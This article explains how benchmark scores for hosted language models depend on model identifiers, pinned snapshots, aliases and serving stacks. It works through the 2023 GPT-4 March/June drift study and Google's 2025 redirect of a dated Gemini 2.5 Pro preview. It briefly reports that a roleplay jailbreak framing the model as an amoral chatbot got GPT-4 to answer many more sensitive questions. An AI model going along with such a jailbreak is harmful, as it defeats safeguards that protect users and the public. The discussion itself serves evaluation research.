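# Model selection and version pinning in cross-vendor language model benchmarks

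## What a benchmark score for a hosted model refers to

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators test many models on the same benchmark and publish the share that each one gets right. Readers use these scores to choose a product, follow technical progress or judge a risk. Most of the leading models are hosted, meaning a company runs the model on its own machines, and outsiders send it text and receive its output through an application programming interface (API).

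The evaluator of a hosted model therefore knows the name in the request and the text of the reply, but little about the system that produced the reply, which the company can change at any time. An evaluation's *roster* is the set of models it compares, with their versions and settings. A roster drawn from several vendors compounds the difficulty because the evaluator must deal with several naming schemes and several such systems.

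### From question to score

GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The evaluator's program puts each question into a prompt template, the fixed text that tells the model how to answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared four public code libraries for GPQA Diamond. It found a different template in each, and default temperatures (a setting for randomness) of 0, 0.5 and 1.

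The program then has to specify a model in its request, and the exact string that does so is the *model identifier*. The string "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" identifies a *snapshot*, one fixed release that the vendor says it will not change. The shorter "gpt-4o" is an *alias*, which points to a snapshot until the vendor points it to another. *Pinning* means requesting a particular snapshot instead of an alias. A date in the string is a common sign of a snapshot, though some snapshot identifiers have no date.

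Along with the model identifier, a request can set the temperature, a limit on the length of the answer and, for many recent models, the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. If the evaluator leaves a setting out, the vendor's default applies. The format of the request can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of tool-using agents, through the company's own API than through the generic format that most vendors also accept.

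The request arrives at a *host*, the company whose machines run the model. For a closed model, the host is usually the developer or a cloud partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers learned in training), so it may have a dozen hosts, and their scores for the same model can differ. The host's *serving stack* is everything in its system, besides the weights, that affects the answer. A router picks a machine. The host may add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the evaluator never sees. Inference software runs the weights on particular chips, sometimes after rounding them to save memory, and safety filters may block or replace the result.

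Pinning does not freeze most of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists changes a provider might make behind a version-pinned name: replacing inference software or hardware, modifying the model in response to a new jailbreak, or switching to a lighter model at peak hours. How often each of these happens is a separate empirical question.

The evaluator uses a grader to score each reply. For GPQA Diamond, this is normally a pattern-matching rule that looks for the letter of the chosen option, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected. The evaluator also needs a policy for failed requests. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong; for its published scores, it tries to resolve all errors first. On benchmarks with free-form answers, the grader is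 often a second language model. That model may also be hosted, with its own identifier and serving stack, so if the evaluator pins the tested model but leaves the judge on an alias, the judge can still change and affect the scores.

### When a name is a stable reference

Public vulnerability records in computer security have long listed the affected versions of a program, so anyone can check whether a given machine runs one of them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) ask what it would take for anyone to check in the same way whether a claim about a hosted model applies to a given system.

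They start with a resolution r, a mapping that takes an identifier i to a system configuration, or to nothing if the identifier no longer works. The configuration includes every component that may materially affect the behaviour under test: weights, system prompts, tools, filters, inference settings, serving code, hardware and routing. A context C is the range of circumstances in which people want to rely on the claim, such as a span of time, a region, a type of account or a combination of these. The identifier i is stable over C if there is a single configuration s such that

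r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C.

An identifier is stable if everyone who uses it within the stated circumstances reaches the same system. The alias "gpt-4o" might therefore be stable for one account over one afternoon and unstable over a year. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and still resolves to something. The second condition is needed because of retirement, the date after which a vendor stops answering requests for a model. A retired name is stable because every request to it fails, but nobody can check an old score against it. An unbound claim may still be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but a later reader has no way to find that system again.

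Git, which most software developers use to track versions of their code, has three kinds of reference that differ in how firmly they are fixed. A branch is a name that moves forward whenever someone adds new work, and a model alias behaves in the same way. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but only by convention, since the owner of the code can move or delete it. A dated model snapshot is similar because its stability depends on the vendor's promise. Git computes a commit hash from the content itself, so any change to the content produces a different hash. Hosted models have no commonly used equivalent. Evaluators can't hash a closed model because they don't have its files. They can download an open-weight model and hash its weight files, but that hash doesn't cover the rest of the serving stack.

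Taken literally, the definition is very strict. It treats hardware and routing as part of the configuration, so a vendor that spreads requests over two generations of chips would fail it within minutes. How strict it is in practice depends on the meaning of "materially". Ristea and Mavroudis set no threshold for it, and their measurements of the backend label that OpenAI returns show how fast the machinery behind even a dated snapshot can vary. For benchmarks, a workable reading is that a difference is material if it moves scores by more than the ordinary variation between runs. Applying it requires knowing how large that variation is.

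### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities by a formula that Chauvin and colleagues give as

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. It then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in contention and their numbers differ by 1. At T = 1 the leading token has a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 it has 88%, and as T approaches 0 it approaches certainty. Software treats a temperature of exactly 0 as an instruction always to take the leading token.

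Most hosted services can return different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which ought to make the output repeatable. The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Researchers disagree about why the order varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) quotes that explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result each time, so thread timing cannot be affecting the result there.

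Their own explanation is batching. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up its sums, which affects rounding. One user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

Thinking Machines tested this on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B. They asked it 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Making the output repeatable also made the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with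 the faster of two repeatable versions.

Whether such splits affect a score depends on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one example, two tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which reversed their order. When a model reasons at length, an early swap can change thousands of later tokens. The accuracy of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the twelve combinations on AIME'24, a mathematics competition set. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Computing at higher numerical precision eliminated the AIME'24 variation. Evaluators who run the model themselves can choose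 the precision and batch size, but those who use a hosted service normally cannot choose either.

### How large a gap two scores need

Randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions both add error to its score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the score and the model's true rate on the whole pool.

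For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 74% to 86%. The difference between two independent scores near 80% has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4.0 points. Two such scores must differ by 1.96 times that, about 8 points or 16 questions, before an evaluator can tell the models apart at the 95% level.

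Some differences between published benchmark scores are not statistically significant. Google reported a GPQA Diamond score of 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the two scores do not differ significantly. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and got averages from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not significant either, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range.

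The 8-point threshold assumes that the evaluator knows only the two totals. Comparing the models question by question can lower it, because models tend to find the same questions hard. The variance of the difference between models A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the last term grows with their agreement. In a hypothetical case, A gets 164 of the 198 questions right and B gets 152, a gap of 6.1 points. If the totals are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points and the gap is not significant. But if A alone was right on 18 questions, B alone on 6, and they agreed on the other 174, a paired comparison reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, which makes the gap significant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the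 same as that of one model's score. This rule of thumb lowers the threshold for the GPQA example from 8 points to between 5 and 6.

Asking each question K times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. It divides the variance from random answers by K but leaves the variance from the choice of questions unchanged. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart by their totals from single runs, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour being tested and can turn randomness that repetition would remove into differences between questions, which repetition does not reduce.

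Pairing requires both models' results on every question, and many published tables give only averages. The right threshold also depends on what the score is for. The NIST report summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Someone checking whether the system behind a name has changed since last month needs only the first, and because the questions stay the same, the only relevant noise is the variation between runs.

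These formulas all assume that the system stays the same throughout a run. If a vendor points an alias to a different model partway through, the average mixes two models' scores, but the error bar looks as narrow as before. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from ten governments' testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording the model version, provider and settings with every log. To detect faulty serving, it also advises first running an exploratory set of two to five questions and comparing the result with published scores. On five questions, the score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so this check will detect very little besides a badly broken server.

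## GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By early July 2023, ChatGPT users had been complaining for weeks that GPT-4 was getting worse. The Decoder's report *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* quoted a 13 July post in which Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied this and wrote that the company made each new version smarter than the one before. He guessed that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

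Within days, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which seemed to prove the users right. Much of that fall came from the choice of questions. The paper made version drift, a change in behaviour under the same model name, widely known, although it compared two versions with separate names.

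### The design and the results

OpenAI's API then offered two snapshots of GPT-4 and two of the cheaper GPT-3.5, one from March 2023 and one from June. For GPT-4 the identifiers were "gpt-4-0314" and "gpt-4-0613". Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to both snapshots of each model, at a temperature of 0.1 and with the default system prompt. The first version of their paper, in July, covered four tasks. The revision of October 2023 covered eight, with these results:

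| Task (number of questions, where stated) | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
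| Programming problems (50) | Accepted as submitted | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | Little change |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

On five of the eight tasks, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. A lower number was not always a worse result. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June, and Chen and colleagues thought this was probably because OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. When they put each of these questions inside a popular jailbreak, a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

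Ordinary variation between runs cannot explain differences of this size. GPT-3.5 changed its answers to about 27% of the opinion survey questions between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

### Five hundred primes

The prime-number test in the first version of the paper had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step before answering. Fortune (2023) misreported the result, saying that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. The figure was the share of 500 different numbers that GPT-4 got right.

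In their July 2023 newsletter post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out a more serious problem. All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a share q of the numbers in a test are prime, and a model recognises a share a of the primes and a share b of the composites. Then

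accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

A program that always answers "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is q, which is 100% on a set of primes and 50% on a set that is half composites. A program that always answers "composite" has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0% on the first set and 50% on the second. Their scores on the all-prime set differ by 100 points even though neither program does any arithmetic.

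Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. They used 500 numbers in the same range, 1,000 to 20,000, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and were guessing, and that each model's default guess had changed between March and June.

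In their revision, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn at random from the same range. GPT-4's March version recognised 488 of the primes and 352 of the composites, 840 in total. The June version recognised 12 primes and 499 composites, 511 in total. The well-known 97.6% and 2.4% are the two versions' scores on the primes alone. The June version answered "composite" to 987 of the 1,000 questions, so it behaved almost exactly like the second of the two programs.

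Even the revised comparison depends on the share of primes among the questions, q. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. If the questions used numbers drawn at random from that range, q would be about 0.11, and with the same recognition rates the March version would score 73% and the June version 89%, which is also the score for always answering "composite".

The choice of composites also matters, and may explain why the two teams judged the March version so differently. About two-thirds of the composites in this range end in an even digit or a 5, which rules them out as primes. A model that checked only the last digit and called every other number prime would recognise about 67% of randomly drawn composites. The March version recognised 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all composites with these endings from their set. The similar rates do not prove that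 GPT-4 worked this way, but the transcripts in the revision are consistent with it, since the March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 but made an error on 4323, which is divisible by 3.

The teams also disagreed about whether the March version was working through the problem. Both quoted a reply in which the model lists the primes up to 139 to check against 19997, then states that none of them divides it, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a pretence of reasoning, while Chen and colleagues presented it as a set of correct steps. Chen and colleagues inspected eight randomly chosen replies by hand and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. They also noted that when asked about 19997 again, the model did go through the primes one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that there is a grey area, but would count a reply as clear evidence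 of reasoning if it gave the remainder for every division.

The March version scored higher when it wrote out steps, whatever their quality. It got 84.0% on the balanced set when told to think step by step and 59.6% without that instruction. The June version ignored the instruction, so it scored about the same with it (51.1%) as without it (51.0%). Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]".

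### Correct code in the wrong wrapping

Much of the score on the programming task depended on formatting. The problems came from LeetCode, a website that automatically judges solutions to programming exercises, and the prompt asked for only the code. The March version of GPT-4 returned only code, while the June version added a line of formatting marks above and below it. Chat windows use these marks to display a code block, but they are not valid Python. Chen and colleagues submitted the replies unedited, and the share that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

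Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model was marked down for output meant to be more helpful. They also wrote that the paper had not evaluated whether the code was correct, which was not quite right, since LeetCode's judge accepts only programs that pass its tests. But a correct program still failed if it had formatting marks around it, so the score mixed correctness with formatting.

In the revision, the researchers stripped out the extra text. The March version of GPT-4 still scored 52%, but the June version rose to 70%. GPT-3.5 scored 46% in March and 48% in June, up from 22% and 2% for the unedited replies. The original finding for GPT-4 therefore reversed, though 50 problems are too few to settle which version wrote better code. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of 9.6 points and falls just short of significance at the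 95% level.

Chen and colleagues did not withdraw the original result. The prompt had included the words "code only", and software that used the model's output directly would have failed. They proposed that a decline in following instructions was a common cause of many of the changes, and tested this with a new set of simple instructions. One was to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but in the example they give, the June version did use the brackets and failed because it wrote "Yes" with a capital letter. The results for another instruction, not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", support their explanation better, with compliance falling from 74% to 19%.

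Strict format requirements could also lower the older version's score. For questions that needed several searches, the researchers used an agent from LangChain, a popular software framework, which required every reply to be in a fixed format. In one case the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error message. Failures like this help explain the March version's score of 1.2%, and they make the rise to 37.8% in June poor evidence that GPT-4 had become better at finding facts.

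### Behaviour and ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour is weak evidence of a change in its abilities. A model acquires its abilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that companies repeat regularly, shapes how the model responds to a given prompt. On this account, abilities should stay much the same between updates, while behaviour can vary a great deal.

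The best evidence for this reading is the revised paper's task on happy numbers. A whole number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. Without an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The two versions scored similarly when both answered directly, and the large gap appeared only when the March version wrote out its working. Its replies then averaged 2,164 characters, while the June version's averaged 10. The June version answered "1" to about three-quarters of the questions, and a program that always answered "1" would have scored about 33%.

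These numbers suggest that the update changed whether GPT-4 wrote out its steps. They don't show that the June version could still carry out those steps correctly. Showing that would require a prompt that made it write them out and restored its score to the March level. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that there was no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but it rests more on how companies usually train models than on the scores in this exchange.

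Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability may be little comfort to someone using a model, whose prompt has stopped working either way. The distinction matters more for interpreting benchmarks. An evaluator who keeps the prompt and marking rule fixed can show that two versions behave differently under those conditions. To claim that one version has lost an ability, the evaluator also needs to try other prompts and check the marking for artefacts.

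### Two names, two versions

In June 2023 OpenAI's alias "gpt-4" still pointed to the March snapshot. Tech.co reported that applications using "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" would move to the new models automatically on 27 June. A developer who had used the alias and changed nothing would then have reached a different model, which is version drift. Chen and colleagues' results indicate how large the change could be.

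A developer who had pinned "gpt-4-0314" could keep using the March version. The study was possible because the researchers could likewise request either snapshot by name. Their comparison shows that the two snapshots differ, but it provides no evidence that either one changed after release. Detecting such a change would require testing the same identifier repeatedly over time.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) incorrectly says that the fall from 52% to 10% in directly executable code happened "without any version change". The two figures come from different versions of GPT-4, and most of the fall came from the formatting marks.

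OpenAI treated the matter as a difference between versions. In a 20 July blog update quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the company wrote that most metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also reminded developers that they could pin a version. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had extended the availability of the March snapshots from 13 September 2023 to at least 13 June 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, which made them hard to use for reproducible research.

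### What an update does to individual answers

Comparing average scores misses most of the changes between versions. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by 4.5 points from March to June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On the visual puzzles, the June version scored higher but failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this effect in more recent models. They call a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

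negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right).

Their main comparison covered five updates within families of small open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Sheng and Lu ran the models themselves at temperature 0, so no vendor could change the system during the test. A selection of their results shows how little the change in the total score reveals about the losses:

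| Benchmark | Update | Change in score (points) | Right before | Of these, now wrong | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |
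| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |

The first row covers 3,000 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is 63 questions. The newer Qwen model missed 365 questions that the older one had got right, so it must have got about 428 right that the older one had missed. In total, nearly 800 answers switched between right and wrong. In a paired comparison, the gain has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which makes it statistically significant. An evaluator could correctly report that the new version is better on this benchmark, while a user who relied on the old version's correct answers would lose more than a quarter of them.

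Larger score improvements did not come with much lower negative flip rates. On MMLU-Pro, the five updates changed the score by −0.6 to +14.2 points, but the negative flip rate stayed between 24.7% and 29.3%.

Some of this churn is probably luck. The models answered the MMLU-Pro questions without written reasoning, and the older Qwen model got only about 42% of them right. Some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version would not reliably repeat. On GSM8K, where the same model got about 90% right, the update lost very few correct answers. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version, so their flip rates do not separate lasting losses from changes in nearly random answers. Repeating each question several times, as Chen and colleagues did in effect when they ran the survey twice, would help distinguish them.

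Chishti and colleagues saw a similar unevenness in a much smaller study of hosted models, testing 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models through Anthropic's web interface. Across versions, results on authentication and database query tasks stayed stable, while tasks requiring structured JSON output regressed more often. Because the study used so few prompts and gave no exact model identifiers, its results are more an illustration than a measurement.

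Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which answers an update would break. The older model's confidence predicted this fairly well on multiple-choice questions. When the Qwen update broke one MMLU-Pro answer and kept another, the older model had been less confident in the broken one 81% of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 45%, no better than chance, though this is a rough estimate from only 15 flips. None of the other signals they tried worked across all tasks and updates, so an evaluator who needs to know whether a new version still passes particular questions has to run those questions again.

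## Google's redirect of a dated Gemini version in 2025

In May 2025, Google began redirecting requests for the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on its main developer API to a newer version dated 6 May. Evaluators who had pinned the March version were then testing a different model, even though they had changed nothing. By contrast, after OpenAI released the June 2023 version of GPT-4, developers could still request the March version by its dated name.

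### One name, three models

The March version had two identifiers. According to Google's (2026) Gemini API changelog, the company released "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25" as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" as a preview model on 4 April. Vendors offer preview models before general release, with weaker promises about stability and advance notice. Developers paid for the preview and could keep using the experimental model for free.

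On 6 May Google released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06" and wrote in the changelog that preview-03-25 would "automatically point to the new version". Google had not given notice of this in any earlier entry. Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) that developers did not need to do anything to get the improved model and that the price stayed the same.

The May version lasted about seven weeks under its own name. On 5 June Google released another preview, 06-05, and announced that on 26 June it would redirect 05-06 to "gemini-2.5-pro", the name of the coming stable release. A forum post by the company, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), gave an earlier date of 19 June. The redirect came on the 26th and covered both dated previews. On the Gemini API, the three names therefore led to these models:

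| Period in 2025 | preview-03-25 | preview-05-06 | exp-03-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April to 5 May | March version | Not yet released | March version |
| 6 May to 25 June | May version | May version | March version, while access lasted |
| From 26 June | Stable release | Stable release | Shut down |

In November Google set 2 December as the date for shutting down the preview names altogether.

### Routes that kept the March version

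Google's announcements did not make clear which routes still led to the March version, so developers tested them. On 7 May, one developer asked in the Google developer forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) why requests for exp-03-25 still reached the old model. Another user answered that Google had redirected only the paid preview name.

The free route soon closed. A developer posting in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long forum thread started by the user H_Express, reported that Kilpatrick had announced a "temporary pause" in free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand. The developer suspected demand had risen because people had learned that exp-03-25 was the real March model, but offered only the timing as evidence.

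Google also sells access to Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, which used the same identifiers. A developer in the thread compared the text, the token counts and the log probabilities for possible next tokens that each identifier returned there, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed to make random draws repeatable. The results for preview-03-25 were identical to those for exp-03-25 and completely different from those for preview-05-06.

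Hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, so the difference in one pair could have been noise, but the identical pair suggests that noise was small in this test. The developer did not give the number of prompts or repetitions, which makes the result hard to check. By 6 June, Google's Vertex documentation page for the model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), no longer listed preview-03-25. A later comment in the forum thread gave 15 July as the expected end of access.

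If the test was right, the identifier referred to different models on different hosts as well as at different times. Two teams testing "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" on 8 May, one through the Gemini API and the other through Vertex AI, could have reported results for different models under the same name. Software between the evaluator and the host could also substitute a model. In *Incorrect gemini-2.5-pro-exp-3-25 model listed or running*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that the editor showed preview-06-05 as the running model after the user had selected the experimental March version.

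### What changed between March and May

Google published scores for both versions in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which it updated on 9 May. Google ran the old version under the name exp-03-25.

| Benchmark | Subject | March version | May version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Writing code | 70.4% | 75.6% | +5.2 |
| Aider Polyglot, edits only | Editing code | 68.6% | 72.7% | +4.1 |
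| Aider Polyglot, whole files | Editing code | 74.0% | 76.5% | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 63.8% | 63.2% | −0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 84.0% | 83.0% | −1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 18.8% | 17.8% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 83.0% | −3.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 52.9% | 50.8% | −2.1 |
| MMMU | Reasoning about images | 81.7% | 79.6% | −2.1 |
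| Vibe-Eval | Understanding images | 69.4% | 65.6% | −3.8 |
| Global MMLU (Lite) | Knowledge in many languages | 89.8% | 88.6% | −1.2 |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | Recall from long texts | 94.5% | 93.0% | −1.5 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | Recall from long texts | 83.1% | 82.9% | −0.2 |

The May version did better on two of the eleven benchmarks and worse on the other nine. Google summarised this as similar performance overall with a significant improvement in code. Many of the declines are too small to be meaningful on their own. A one-point drop on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions, and AIME 2025 has 30 problems. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so its 2.1-point decline is about 90 questions. That is right at the threshold for significance at the 95% level if the scores are treated as independent, and a paired comparison would probably put it past the threshold.

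The clearest gain was in web design. On WebDev Arena, where people choose between two models' web apps, the May version rated 147 Elo points above its predecessor, according to Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Under the standard Elo formula, that lead means winning about 70% of direct comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−147/400)) ≈ 0.70). Google later acknowledged that the update had drawbacks. When the June preview came out, Kilpatrick said it closed the gap on "03-25 regressions", as quoted in the news report *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

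The redirect also changed what Google's safety tests covered. Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests for dangerous capabilities on the May version, which solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version. Google relied on the March results for weapons-related knowledge, machine learning research and deceptive behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz questioned in *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* whether it was responsible to release new frontier versions with little explanation and automatically send users' queries to them.

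### A test from 5 to 8 May

Suppose an evaluator started a benchmark on the Gemini API on 5 May and finished it on 8 May, always requesting preview-03-25. If the March version answered a share w of the questions, and the questions came in random order, the expected score is

w × (March score) + (1 − w) × (May score).

If a third of the questions were answered before the redirect, Google's LiveCodeBench figures give an expected score of 70.4/3 + 2 × 75.6/3, or about 73.9%, which matches neither version's score. On GPQA Diamond, the same mixture would give 83.3%, which is too close to both versions' scores to distinguish from either.

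Running several benchmarks one after another could do more damage. Each score would then be a correct measurement of one version, but the set would combine two:

| What the evaluator ran | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March version throughout | 70.4% | 86.7% |
| May version throughout | 75.6% | 83.0% |
| Code on 5 May, mathematics on 8 May | 70.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics on 5 May, code on 8 May | 75.6% | 86.7% |

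"gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" has the lower score on both tests in the third row and the higher score on both in the fourth. The rows differ only in the order in which the evaluator ran the benchmarks. That order also affects comparisons with other vendors. Google's table lists xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 70.6% on LiveCodeBench, so Gemini would appear level with it in one case and five points ahead in the other.

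Retries can also mix the versions. If an evaluator completed nearly all requests on 5 May and resent the failed ones on 8 May, the retries would have returned answers from the May version. The failed requests might not be a random sample, because questions that need long answers are more likely to time out.

The redirect may have affected a public benchmark. A developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* pointed to a chart of models' recall of long fiction, where exp-03-25 scored about 90% at 120,000 tokens. The chart's scores for preview-03-25 were much lower and nearly identical to those for preview-05-06. The developer thought the redirect had sent the preview-03-25 requests to the May model. That is plausible, but it requires the benchmark's operators to have run preview-03-25 on or after 6 May, and the post does not include the date of the run.

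### The modelVersion field

The metadata in each Gemini API response includes a field called modelVersion, which exposed the redirect. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the user MichaelAi posted part of a response to a request for preview-03-25, and its modelVersion was "models/gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06". The 7 May response from the experimental route still had "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25" in that field.

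An evaluator's program could therefore have compared the requested name with the returned one after every answer and stopped at the first mismatch. It would have needed to ignore the prefix "models/", which appears in only one of these responses. An evaluator who had saved the field could also have repaired a mixed run by separating the answers by version and rerunning the March portion on preview-05-06. To complete the run on the March version instead, the evaluator would have needed the experimental route or Vertex AI.

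Without the field, the evaluator would have had to rely on timestamps and the changelog. Google gave the day of the redirect but not the hour, so answers from 6 May could have come from either version.

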